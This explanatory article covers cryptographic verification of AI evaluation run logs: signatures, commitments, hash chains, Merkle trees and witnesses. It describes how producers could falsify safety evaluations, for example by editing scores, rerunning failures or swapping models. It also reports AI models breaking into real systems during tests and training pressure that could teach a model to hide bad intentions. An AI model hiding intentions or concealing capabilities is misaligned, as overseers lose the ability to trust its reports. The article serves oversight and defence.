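# Verifying AI run logs with signatures, pinned builds and zero-knowledge proofs

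## What a run log claims and how it can be false

A run log is a set of records, each giving the input, settings, steps and output of one run of an AI system. Companies keep these logs to find faults and bill customers. They also cite them as evidence of safety, for instance when a developer reports how often a new model refused dangerous requests in testing. The party that runs the system, called the producer, usually writes the log too, and often has the most to gain from a favourable record. The monitor is the outside party that relies on the log, such as a regulator, an independent evaluator, a customer or the other side of a treaty. It normally saw none of the runs.

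Several tools let a monitor check parts of a log without taking the producer's word. They include digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computer carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data it used. Each tool supports only some of the claims in a log, so it helps to separate the claims first.

### Seven claims in one record

Suppose a developer evaluates a new model's safety in 10,000 runs. In each run, the model reads 724 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), some of which come from a web search result, and writes a 300-token reply. A separate program, the grader, scores the reply. The log shows "pass" for all 10,000 runs, and the developer gives it to a regulator to justify releasing the model.

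A regulator who accepts that log accepts at least seven claims. In the table, "weights" are the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and the "harness" is the software that feeds the model prompts, runs its tools and scores its answers.

| Claim | In the example | What a dishonest producer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The developer issued this record | Disown an embarrassing record, or pass off its own record as an independent evaluator's |
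| Integrity | Nobody has changed the record since | Edit "fail" to "pass" afterwards |
| Time | The run took place on the stated date | Backdate a run made after the release |
| Coverage | The 10,000 records are all the runs there were | Omit failures, or repeat failed runs and keep the best attempt |
| Program and weights | The named model ran, in the stated harness | Substitute a cheaper or better-behaved model, or change the harness |
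| Output | The reply and score follow from that program and input | Write the reply or the score by hand |
| Outside inputs | The search result came from a real search | Invent the result |

Editing a score is the crudest of these cheats, and repeating failed runs is probably the hardest to detect. Suppose the model fails 5% of the time, independently on each attempt. A complete log of 10,000 runs would show about 500 failures. If the producer discards those 500 records and repeats the runs, about 25 fail again, and a third attempt at the 25 leaves one or two. The producer has used about 5% more compute and now has a log with almost no failures. Checking the records one at a time will find nothing wrong, because the right model did produce each reply from the stated input.

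Substitution can also happen in commercial services. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) point out in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that customers who reach a model over the internet cannot tell whether they are getting the version they paid for or one that is cheaper to run, since the difference in quality may be hard to notice. In a safety evaluation, the producer may instead have an incentive to test a cautious version and release a different one under the same name. A changed harness has much the same effect even with the right weights. For example, someone could add a line to the prompt telling the model to refuse everything doubtful, or use a grader that passes empty replies.

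A log can also be incomplete without anyone cheating. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The search found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August 2026, while they were assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and found a fourth incident in it. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic had every record and wanted to find the incidents, but its first account was still incomplete, and a monitor who received only the first set of transcripts could not have known that others were missing.

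### A producer that cheats when it expects to get away with it

How much of a log a monitor needs to check depends on the kind of producer it expects. An honest producer's log needs no checking, but if the producer will cheat whatever the consequences, the monitor must check every record. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced an intermediate case, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but only when detection is unlikely. This describes fairly well a company with a reputation to lose, or a state with mixed feelings about a treaty it has signed.

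Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, applies the concept to rival nations that have agreed to restrain AI development. The producer declares that a computation *f* on input *x* gave output *y*, and the monitor later picks some of these declarations to check, for example by rerunning the computation. Cankaya considers cheats that are subtler than an edited score. A producer could hide messages in small variations of the output, alter the software that runs the model, or add unreported work to a batch, the group of requests that a chip processes together.

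The covert adversary gains *G* if its cheating goes unnoticed and loses *L* if the monitor catches it. If the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating has a positive expected value when (1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or equivalently when *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the loss equals the gain, the chance of detection must be at least 50%.

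Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 runs failed and the producer changed their scores. The monitor rechecks *m* records at random, with a check that always detects a false record. The chance that none of the 50 is rechecked is close to (1 − *m*/10,000)^50. With 100 rechecks the monitor catches the producer about 40% of the time, and with 600 about 95%. A monitor can therefore deter this kind of cheating by rechecking 6% of the log, or much less if the penalty is heavy. Random sampling works badly when only one record is false. If one run showed the model doing something alarming and the producer rewrote only that record, 600 rechecks would find it 6% of the time.

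The calculation also depends on two conditions. The false records must be in the log, because a sample of the log can't include a run that the producer left out. The log must also be final before the monitor chooses which records to check, because otherwise the producer could correct those records before handing them over.

### Hash functions and commitments

The keeper of a log can use a hash function to commit to its contents in advance without handing it over. The function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called a digest, which serves as a fingerprint of the file. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same digest, and a tiny change in the input gives a digest that looks unrelated. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

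Different files with the same digest must exist, because there are more possible files than digests. A hash function is secure if such a pair is too hard to find. Nobody has published a pair for SHA-256, and finding one by trial and error would take around 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make. If the developer in the example publishes the digest of its log on the day the evaluation ends, it can no longer change a "fail" to a "pass" unnoticed. The regulator hashes the log it receives and compares the 64-character result with the published digest.

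A published digest used in this way is a simple commitment, a value that ties its author to some data without necessarily showing the data. Balan and colleagues give the two properties that cryptographers require of a commitment. It is *binding* if its author cannot later open it to different data, and *hiding* if it reveals nothing about the data. A scheme can have one property without the other.

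If a producer commits to a single score by publishing the bare digest of the word "pass", the commitment is binding but hides nothing, because anyone can hash "pass" and "fail" and see which digest matches. The producer could instead shift each letter of the score along the alphabet by a secret amount and publish the result, XKZT. The hidden word is "pass" if the shifts are 8, 10, 7 and 1, and "fail" if they are 18, 10, 17 and 8. This hides the score perfectly, because an outsider learns nothing from XKZT, but it isn't binding, because the producer can wait and reveal whichever set of shifts is convenient.

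The usual way to get both properties is to hash the data together with a long random number *r*. The producer publishes *H*(*r*, record), where *H* is the hash function, and keeps *r* secret. An outsider can no longer check a guess of "pass" or "fail" without also guessing *r*. To open the commitment, the producer reveals *r* and the record, and the monitor hashes them and compares the result with the published hash. If the developer commits to each of the 10,000 records separately, the regulator can have a random 600 opened while the other 9,400 stay private.

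A commitment preserves a record whether or not it is true, including a search result that the producer invented before publishing the digest. Of the seven claims, a commitment supports integrity from publication onward, and it shows that the record existed by then. A producer can also commit to a model's weights, which helps with the claim about program and weights, but other evidence is needed to connect a given reply to those weights.

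### How monitors manage now

Outside reviews of AI developers rely on access, questions and some good faith, and very little on signatures, pinned builds or zero-knowledge proofs. The best-documented examples come from METR's work with Anthropic.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure. The reviewers read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report and asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant capability. They then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. By publication they had completed one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. They could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power it had used for successive models. Anthropic had first indicated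 that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

That correction is good evidence that questioning works on a producer willing to look again, but much weaker evidence that it works on one that wants to mislead. One interview with one employee does little to guard against deliberate deception.

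Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October 2026. It assessed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. They worked solely from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, and made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and readers who have only that version cannot check this conclusion.

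Access has since widened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. The stated reason for showing evidence to evaluators but not to everyone is that some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but this time METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. They also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

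*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions of that report differed. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Both can be honest summaries of the same evidence, but they leave a reader with rather different impressions.

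When an evaluator has deep access, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the producer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators such as METR not to lie, and argues that evaluators should publish enough evidence for others to judge their reasoning. Cotra also thinks the current enthusiasm for verification is misplaced at a more basic level, because companies' claims about safety are too high-level and imprecise to verify cleanly, and more and better evidence is needed first. This seems right about a claim like "the risk is low". It applies less to a run log, where "these weights produced this reply from this input" is either true or false. Verified logs would provide some of the concrete evidence Cotra wants, though somebody still has to argue from 10,000 passes to a conclusion about risk.

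The European Union's AI Act does not fill the gap either. It requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and follow how the system operates. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases, and Article 21 lets authorities obtain them on a reasoned request. None of these articles requires a signature, a published digest or a copy held by an independent party. Article 15 requires protection against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, but whoever keeps the log is authorised and is best placed to rewrite it. The duties also apply to systems in high-risk uses, so they would not normally cover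 a developer's safety evaluation of a general-purpose model.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review (July 2026), in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", reported that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

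### A three-step proposal

One proposal for making safety evaluations checkable borrows from software distribution, where a supplier can publish the digest of every component so that two people can confirm they have the same system. AI models generally have no equivalent. A model's weights may change from one day to the next while its name stays the same, and outsiders cannot confirm that the model in a published safety test is the one they are using.

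First, the developer publishes an identity hash as part of the name of every model version it deploys, and runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output. Second, the developer runs the tests behind the system card inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a machine whose contents its operator is not supposed to read or alter. The system card is the document that reports a new model's safety results. The hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded, and the test record includes full transcripts and digests of the inputs. Third, the developer places an exact copy of the deployed model in escrow and commits in advance to when it will become public. The suggested time is when openly available models are already ahead on every risk the developer tracks, so that release would add little danger. Anyone could then check the copy against the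 published hash and replay the transcripts. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular outputs without revealing the weights.

In the example evaluation, the first two steps would make it much harder to swap the model or write replies by hand, provided that the hash covers the harness and settings as well as the weights. The third step adds a threat of later exposure, which can deter a covert adversary. That threat is weaker if the reveal waits for public models to catch up, because it then has no fixed date, and the producer will give less weight to a penalty that may arrive in several years than to one due next month. Until the reveal, someone has to guard a complete copy of a valuable and possibly dangerous model.

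This scheme leaves two of the seven claims largely unverified. The first concerns the web search result, which enters the protected machine from outside, so the hardware will record an invented page just as it would a real one. The second concerns coverage. Even if a transcript is complete for the session it records, the producer could have run the whole evaluation three times, each time in a sealed machine, and published only the best run.

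## Signatures: who issued a record and whether it changed

A published digest lets readers check whether a log has changed, but anyone can hash a file and post the result, so the digest alone doesn't show who wrote the log. A digital signature ties the log's contents to whoever holds a particular secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

A signature scheme has three algorithms:

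- *Generate keys* produces a random secret key and the public key that matches it.
- *Sign* takes the secret key and a message and returns a signature.
- *Verify* takes the public key, the message and the signature and returns "valid" or "invalid".

The standard security requirement for a signature scheme is unforgeability under chosen messages. The attacker is assumed to have the public key and to be able to ask the key holder to sign any messages it likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The scheme is unforgeable if such an attacker, with any realistic amount of computing power, has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. AI developers need this protection because outsiders choose much of what goes into their logs, including the prompts that users send.

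Ed25519, a widely used scheme, works with points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the number from the result. All users share a fixed point *B*. The secret key gives a number *a*, and the public key is *A* = *aB*. To sign a message *M*, the key holder derives a new number *r*, computes *R* = *rB* and the hash *h* = *H*(*R*, *A*, *M*), and sets *s* = *r* + *ha*. The signature is the pair (*R*, *s*). The monitor recomputes *h* and checks that *sB* = *R* + *hA*, which holds for a signature made this way because *sB* = *rB* + *haB*. If one character of the message changes, so does *h*, and the check fails.

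### Signing one record

Take run 4,217 of the example evaluation, which the grader scored as a pass. The prompt and reply are long, so the record can hold their digests instead. In JSON, a common text format for data, the record might look like this:

```
{"input":"sha256:5e1c…","model":"M-1","reply":"sha256:c07a…","run":4217,"score":"pass","temperature":1,"time":"2026-12-01T10:15:30Z"}
```

(The temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's replies are.)

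A signature covers a record's exact bytes, but a program could write the same record with the fields in another order or with spaces between them. The producer and the monitor therefore need a rule that gives each record exactly one canonical form. Typically, the producer sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces between them and converts the text to bytes. It then hashes and signs those bytes. Ed25519 does the hashing itself, as in the formula above, so the producer gives it the bytes directly. The monitor rebuilds the canonical bytes from the record it received and runs the verify algorithm on them.

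Small differences in encoding can make an honest record fail verification. Python normally writes a temperature of one as `1.0`, while JavaScript writes `1`. If the producer signs the first and the monitor rebuilds the second, they compute different values of *h*, and the monitor rejects an unchanged record. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) gives rules against several such problems. For example, some programs write "é" directly, while others write it as `\u00e9`. A record may also contain the same field twice. If "score" appears once as "fail" and once as "pass", programs differ in which value they use, so a dishonest producer could sign one record that two readers would interpret differently. Chueayen requires the monitor to reject any record with a repeated field.

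The monitor also needs to get the public key from somewhere other than the record. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, points out that anyone who can rewrite a record can also put their own public key in it. The signature will then verify, which Farley considers worse than no signature because it gives false assurance.

### A false record with a valid signature

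Suppose run 4,217 failed, but the producer wrote "pass" before signing. The signature is valid, but it shows only that someone with the producer's secret key issued these exact bytes.

The signature supports the claim about who issued the record, but only partly supports the claim that the record hasn't changed. An outsider can't change the score without invalidating the signature, but the producer can change it and sign again. The monitor is protected against such a change only once it holds a signed copy. The signature supports the date no better than the score, since the producer chose both.

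The producer takes a risk by signing. If the monitor later reruns the computation and gets a different reply, it can show a court or the public what the producer originally claimed, without asking them to take its word for it. For a covert adversary, a signature does little to raise the chance of detection *p*, but it can raise the loss *L* by making the evidence harder to dispute.

The same applies if the producer gives a regulator a record of run 4,217 marked "pass" and a customer one marked "fail". Two valid signatures on conflicting records prove that something is wrong, and anyone with the public key can confirm it. The recipients have to compare their copies to find the conflict, and each record needs a number unique to its run. Otherwise, the producer could say the records describe different runs.

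A producer can still try to disown a record by claiming that someone stole its key, and it could leak the key on purpose to make the claim believable. The monitor can best protect itself by having an independent party note the date it first saw the record. A theft reported in June then casts no doubt on a record that the party saw in March.

### Who should hold the key

The value of a signature depends on who can make one. The table compares five arrangements, some of which would apply only if an outside evaluator ran the tests.

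| Key holder | What the signature adds | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | The developer is answerable for the record | It signs a false record |
| Model provider, where another company runs the tests | The provider confirms the request it received and the reply it sent | It uses a cheaper model than the one it names |
| Tool's operator | The search company confirms what it returned | It returns a false page, or helps the producer |
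| Both sides of an exchange | Neither side can change the agreed record alone | They collude, or one refuses to sign |
| Device | The producer's staff cannot sign whatever they like, if the key never leaves the chip | The device signs false data that it receives, or someone extracts the key |

A regulator checking a developer probably gains more from a second signature by a party with different interests than from a stronger signature by the developer. If an evaluator and a developer both sign each exchange, changing a score afterwards requires both to be dishonest. Keeping a signing key inside a trusted execution environment can also help, though the regulator then has to trust the hardware's maker.

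The second signer must be independent. Otherwise a producer could create another key, name it after an auditor and countersign its own records. Farley allows a record to include evidence signed by a third party, but a monitor may count that evidence as independent only if it has obtained the third party's key separately and has its own grounds for believing that the producer doesn't control the key. Even then, the third party has confirmed only its own statement, which the producer could copy into many other records.

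### Stolen keys

A thief who copies the producer's secret key can sign records that look exactly like the producer's. The producer usually responds by revoking the key, which means announcing that monitors should no longer accept it. Revocation deals with new records but leaves old ones in doubt, because the thief can put any date on a forgery. Farley suggests replacing keys regularly and publishing the dates between which each is valid. That limits how long a stolen key is useful for new records, but a thief can still backdate a forgery into the valid period. Chueayen acknowledges that a theft can cast doubt on records from years earlier, and leaves the problem to other mechanisms, such as outside witnesses.

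Forward-secure keys protect the older records. In a simple version, the producer starts the year with a random secret seed and hashes each day's seed to get the next day's. Each seed determines that day's pair of keys. The producer computes all 365 public keys in advance and publishes them, which takes less than 12 kilobytes with Ed25519. At the end of each day, it deletes that day's seed and secret key, keeping only the next seed. Someone who breaks in on day 200 can compute the keys for that day and every later one, but would have to reverse the hash function to get the key for day 199.

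This protects against an intruder, or an employee who gains access later, but not against a dishonest producer. The producer can keep the first seed and sign a record for any day of the year, and the monitor can't confirm that anything was deleted. To catch backdating by the producer, someone else must record what exists on each day, for example in an append-only log.

### Receipt formats proposed in 2026

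Chueayen's and Farley's documents are Internet-Drafts, proposals posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Each has one author, and the IETF has not endorsed either draft or made it a standard. Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, and the August 2026 versions expire in February and March 2027. Both drafts describe receipts, which are signed records of a single model call, tool call or decision.

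Chueayen's receipt records a decision about whether to send a request to a language model. The signed fields include a digest of the request, the model's name, the decision, the policies applied and the time. They don't include the model's reply, and Chueayen tells monitors to reject receipts with extra top-level fields. In the example, such a receipt could show that the developer's system allowed a particular prompt to go to a model called M-1, but not what M-1 wrote or whether the reply passed.

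Farley's format is broader. Its main receipt records whether an AI agent got permission to use a tool, and the signed fields include the tool's name, the decision, the issuer and the time. An optional field holds a digest of related data, and developers can define their own receipt types. A developer could therefore use the format for the example record, with a digest of the transcript and a field for the score. Farley forbids raw prompts in receipts, so the monitor would need the transcript separately to check it against the digest.

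Chueayen is unusually explicit that a valid receipt does not prove when it was made, that the named model ran, that the issuer left nothing out, or that the decision was correct. Chueayen writes that each of these needs evidence from outside the format. Farley likewise treats the supporting evidence in a receipt as the signer's own claim unless an independent party has signed it. These limits are sensible, but a company could easily advertise "cryptographically verified" logs without mentioning them.

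The two formats are also incompatible because they use different rules for writing numbers. Farley's draft itself includes two receipt layouts whose signatures cover different bytes. Farley warns that a monitor who checks one layout's signatures with the other's rule will reject genuine receipts.

### What signing costs

Signing takes much less computation than running a model. The table compares Ed25519 with two versions of ML-DSA, a newer scheme that should also resist attacks by quantum computers. Each scheme's standard fixes the sizes. The times are rough figures for well-optimised software on one core of a 3 GHz processor.

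| Scheme | Public key | One signature | 10,000 signatures | Time to sign 10,000 | Time to verify 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 0.64 MB | 0.3 seconds | 1 second |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 33 MB | 2 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 46 MB | 2 seconds | 1 second |

At about four bytes per token, the 10,000 prompts and replies in the example come to 41 MB. ML-DSA-65 signatures would make the log about 80% larger, which matters little at this scale but could be a nuisance for a service that handles billions of calls. A producer can avoid most of this increase by signing one digest of the whole log. Keeping the secret key safe for years is likely to cost more than computing the signatures.

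### Quantum computers and the warnings of December 2026

A regulator might need a log for decades. A large enough quantum computer could work out the secret number *a* from an Ed25519 public key and then sign anything in the producer's name. Old signatures would then no longer distinguish genuine records from forgeries, and the producer could disown inconvenient records. Digests would be much harder to attack. Farley notes that the best-known quantum search method would still need about 2^128 steps to find an input that matches a given SHA-256 digest.

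ML-DSA relies on different mathematics, involving regular grids of points called lattices. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems of the type that ML-DSA uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by experts who had seen the results in advance, found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the weakest version of ML-DSA. It also found that older attacks need less computation, though they too are far out of reach. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the attack would need a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also concluded that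 lattice-based cryptography remains unbroken.

The result matters mainly because stronger attacks may follow. It shows that enlarging the lattices' structured components would increase security more slowly than experts had believed, although ML-DSA gets its higher security levels by adding more components of the same size. CIRG expects the attack to improve, and recommends the highest security level that each application can support and systems that can replace a scheme quickly. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. For example, a producer could sign each record with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA, and the monitor would accept the record only if both signatures were valid. A forger would have to break both schemes, and the Ed25519 signature would add only 64 bytes.

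A separate set of discoveries may be more urgent. On December 2, 2026, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US government bodies that deal with cybersecurity, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. Both companies have moved up the replacement of their own cryptography to the first half of 2027.

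Neither statement named the weakened schemes. Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that elliptic curves of Ed25519's size are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda's evidence is that the National Security Agency (NSA) advises looking for systems that use these curves but still allows a larger curve and RSA, an older scheme. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, finds this less convincing because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, similarly notes that Ed25519's absence from the NSA's approved list doesn't in itself mean that the scheme is insecure. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Ed25519 is weakened, but building a new log format on it alone is unwise for now.

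The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's reported research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. It urged organisations to move to these standards faster. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this assurance appears to cover the published lattice work and not the undisclosed findings. In October, NIST had planned to stop allowing quantum-vulnerable schemes after 2035, with a 2031 milestone for federal agencies' signatures (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). According to Soghoian, NIST now plans to release a faster timetable soon.

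Chueayen's receipt draft currently permits only Ed25519 signatures, so changing the scheme would need a new version of the format. Farley's draft requires all monitors to support Ed25519 but recommends ML-DSA-65 for new systems, and lets one log contain both. That makes the change easier, but a monitor that keeps accepting new Ed25519 receipts stays exposed to forgery even after the producer has switched. The monitor needs to set a date after which it refuses them. Before then, the producer should sign its older records again with ML-DSA and give the monitor a copy, because once forgery is practical, a new signature on an old log can't show which records were genuine.

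## Append-only logs: whether records are missing, reordered or backdated

Signing 10,000 records one by one doesn't link them to each other. The developer in the example can delete a record, swap two or add a new one with an old date, and the remaining signatures will still verify. An append-only log links each record to those before it. New records go on the end, and changing an older one changes the log's digest, so it no longer matches the copy that other people already hold.

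### From notebooks to hash chains

The idea comes from *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which starts from the laboratory notebook. A scientist who may need to prove the date of an idea writes in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and leaves none blank, so that tampering is hard to hide. Digital files lack this protection. A time-stamping company could sign each document's digest together with the date, but a customer might persuade it to sign a false date.

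Haber and Stornetta therefore had the company include information from the previous certificate in each new one. In simplified form, when document number *n* arrives at time *t* with digest *y*, the company computes

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*L*(*n* − 1), *n*, *t*, *y*)

and signs the result. This is a hash chain. The company can't slip a new document in between numbers 500 and 501, because another customer already holds certificate 501, which depends on certificate 500. It can't prepare a certificate for next week either, because that would have to include requests that haven't arrived yet. The company could still invent a whole false chain, long enough to exhaust anyone who checks it link by link.

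Publishing the latest value prevents that. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used the method since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the *New York Times*. A forger would have to change copies of the newspaper in libraries worldwide.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) uses a hash chain to protect the log of a computer that an attacker might take over. The computer authenticates each entry with a secret key that it replaces after every entry, like the forward-secure keys described earlier. A separate trusted machine holds the first key and can check the whole log. An intruder who takes over the computer at entry 5,000 can delete earlier entries but can't write convincing replacements.

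Schneier and Kelsey say that no method can protect log entries written after an attacker takes over the logging machine. A dishonest developer controls its own machine from the first entry, so only chain values already held outside the developer's control can protect a regulator.

### A Merkle tree of eight records

A hash chain is slow to check because the monitor has to follow it from the record in question to a value it trusts. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) shortened this path by arranging the digests in a tree, a structure Ralph Merkle had invented for another purpose. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) turned the tree into a growing log. Nobody has to trust the log's keeper, as long as auditors keep asking it for proofs.

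Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that identify websites, uses nearly the same tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the exact rules. The digest of record *i* is *h*i = *H*(0, record *i*). Each point further up is *H*(1, left, right), the hash of the two values below it. The leading 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a point inside the tree as a record. With eight records, the tree looks like this:

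```
                    root
               /            \
          n1234              n5678
         /     \            /     \
      n12      n34       n56      n78
     /  \     /  \      /  \     /  \
    h1  h2   h3  h4    h5  h6   h7  h8
```

The developer computes eight digests at the bottom, then four, then two, then a single root, for a total of 15 hashes. It then signs a statement containing the root and the number of records, called a checkpoint.

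Suppose the monitor has the checkpoint and a copy of record 3, and wants to know whether the record is in the log. The developer sends an *inclusion proof* of three hashes: h4, n12 and n5678. The monitor then computes:

- h3 = *H*(0, record 3)
- n34 = *H*(1, h3, h4)
- n1234 = *H*(1, n12, n34)
- root = *H*(1, n1234, n5678)

If the last value matches the signed root, record 3 is in the log. It must also be in third place, because its position determines which value goes on the left at each step. To substitute a different record, the developer would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The monitor sees only hashes of the other seven records, and these hide the records' contents if each record includes a long random number.

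Now the developer adds records 9 to 12 and signs a new root. The new tree joins the old one to a small tree of the four new records, so new root = *H*(1, old root, n9–12). To check that the first eight records are unchanged, the monitor needs only the hash n9–12, which is the *consistency proof*. The monitor hashes n9–12 with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If the developer had changed record 5 from "fail" to "pass", it couldn't find a value of n9–12 that made the two match.

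Most logs don't divide so evenly. If the monitor's old checkpoint covered six records and the new one covers eight, the developer sends n1234, n56 and n78. The monitor first checks that *H*(1, n1234, n56) equals the old root. It then hashes n56 with n78, and hashes n1234 with the result, to get the new root.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. Proving that one of the example's 10,000 records is in the log takes at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes with SHA-256. With a million records, it takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof can need one more hash. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a 3-kilobyte proof, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

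### Split views and witnesses

A consistency proof compares two checkpoints, and a monitor can compare only the checkpoints it has seen. Suppose the developer keeps two logs, one for the regulator in which run 4,217 failed and one for customers in which it passed. The developer only adds entries to each log, so both give valid proofs. Nobody will notice this split view unless the regulator and customers compare roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't prevent split views by itself, so readers have to trust whoever runs the log.

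Witnesses compare a log's checkpoints on behalf of all its readers. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness receives each new checkpoint with a consistency proof, and signs the checkpoint only if the proof shows that it extends the ones the witness signed before. Readers refuse any checkpoint without enough witness signatures. A witness doesn't need to see the records, so the log can stay private, but the witness's signature doesn't show whether the records are true.

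Suppose readers require *N* signatures from a fixed list of *M* witnesses, and *f* of the witnesses will sign anything. An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting logs, so the two logs can collect at most *M* + *f* signatures between them. Each log needs *N*, so the developer can keep up a split view only if *f* is at least 2*N* − *M*. With 15 witnesses, the developer has to corrupt five if the threshold is ten, but none if it is seven, because it can then show one log to seven witnesses and the other to the remaining eight. A high threshold also makes delays more likely. If the threshold is ten, readers must wait whenever six of the 15 witnesses are offline.

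All readers also need to use the same list of witnesses. If the regulator and the customers rely on entirely different witnesses, each group can have a properly witnessed log that conflicts with the other's.

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) adapts this arrangement to private records such as AI receipts. Like Chueayen's and Farley's proposals, it is an individual submission to the IETF with no official status. The producer keeps the records and sends only checkpoints to witnesses. It must declare the longest interval it will leave between checkpoints, so that a missing one is noticeable. A witness must refuse any checkpoint that doesn't extend the last one it accepted, and a witness run by the producer counts only as a copy of the log. If the monitor asks for records 4,000 to 4,999, it can confirm that the producer has left none of them out.

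### Two bounds on time

The date inside a record is only the producer's claim. According to Bayer and colleagues, an author who wants to show that a document existed *before* some moment must cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe. To show that it was made *after* some moment, the author must include something nobody could have predicted before then.

A witnessed checkpoint shows that records existed by a certain time. If a witness dated its signature on a checkpoint November 28, every record the checkpoint covers existed by then, so the developer can't have written any of them after a release on December 1. Witnesses commonly use the *tlog cosignature* format, which takes 72 bytes, including the time. The developer can still backdate a record by up to the interval between checkpoints plus the witness's delay, which is a little over an hour with hourly checkpoints.

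A witnessed root that covers both a record and its signature can also serve as the independent date that protects the record if the key is later stolen or the signature scheme is broken. Bayer and colleagues recommend renewing a timestamp in the same way, by stamping the document and its old certificate together under a newer method before the old method fails. This corrected Haber and Stornetta's earlier advice to renew only the certificate, which doesn't work if the weakness is in the hash function.

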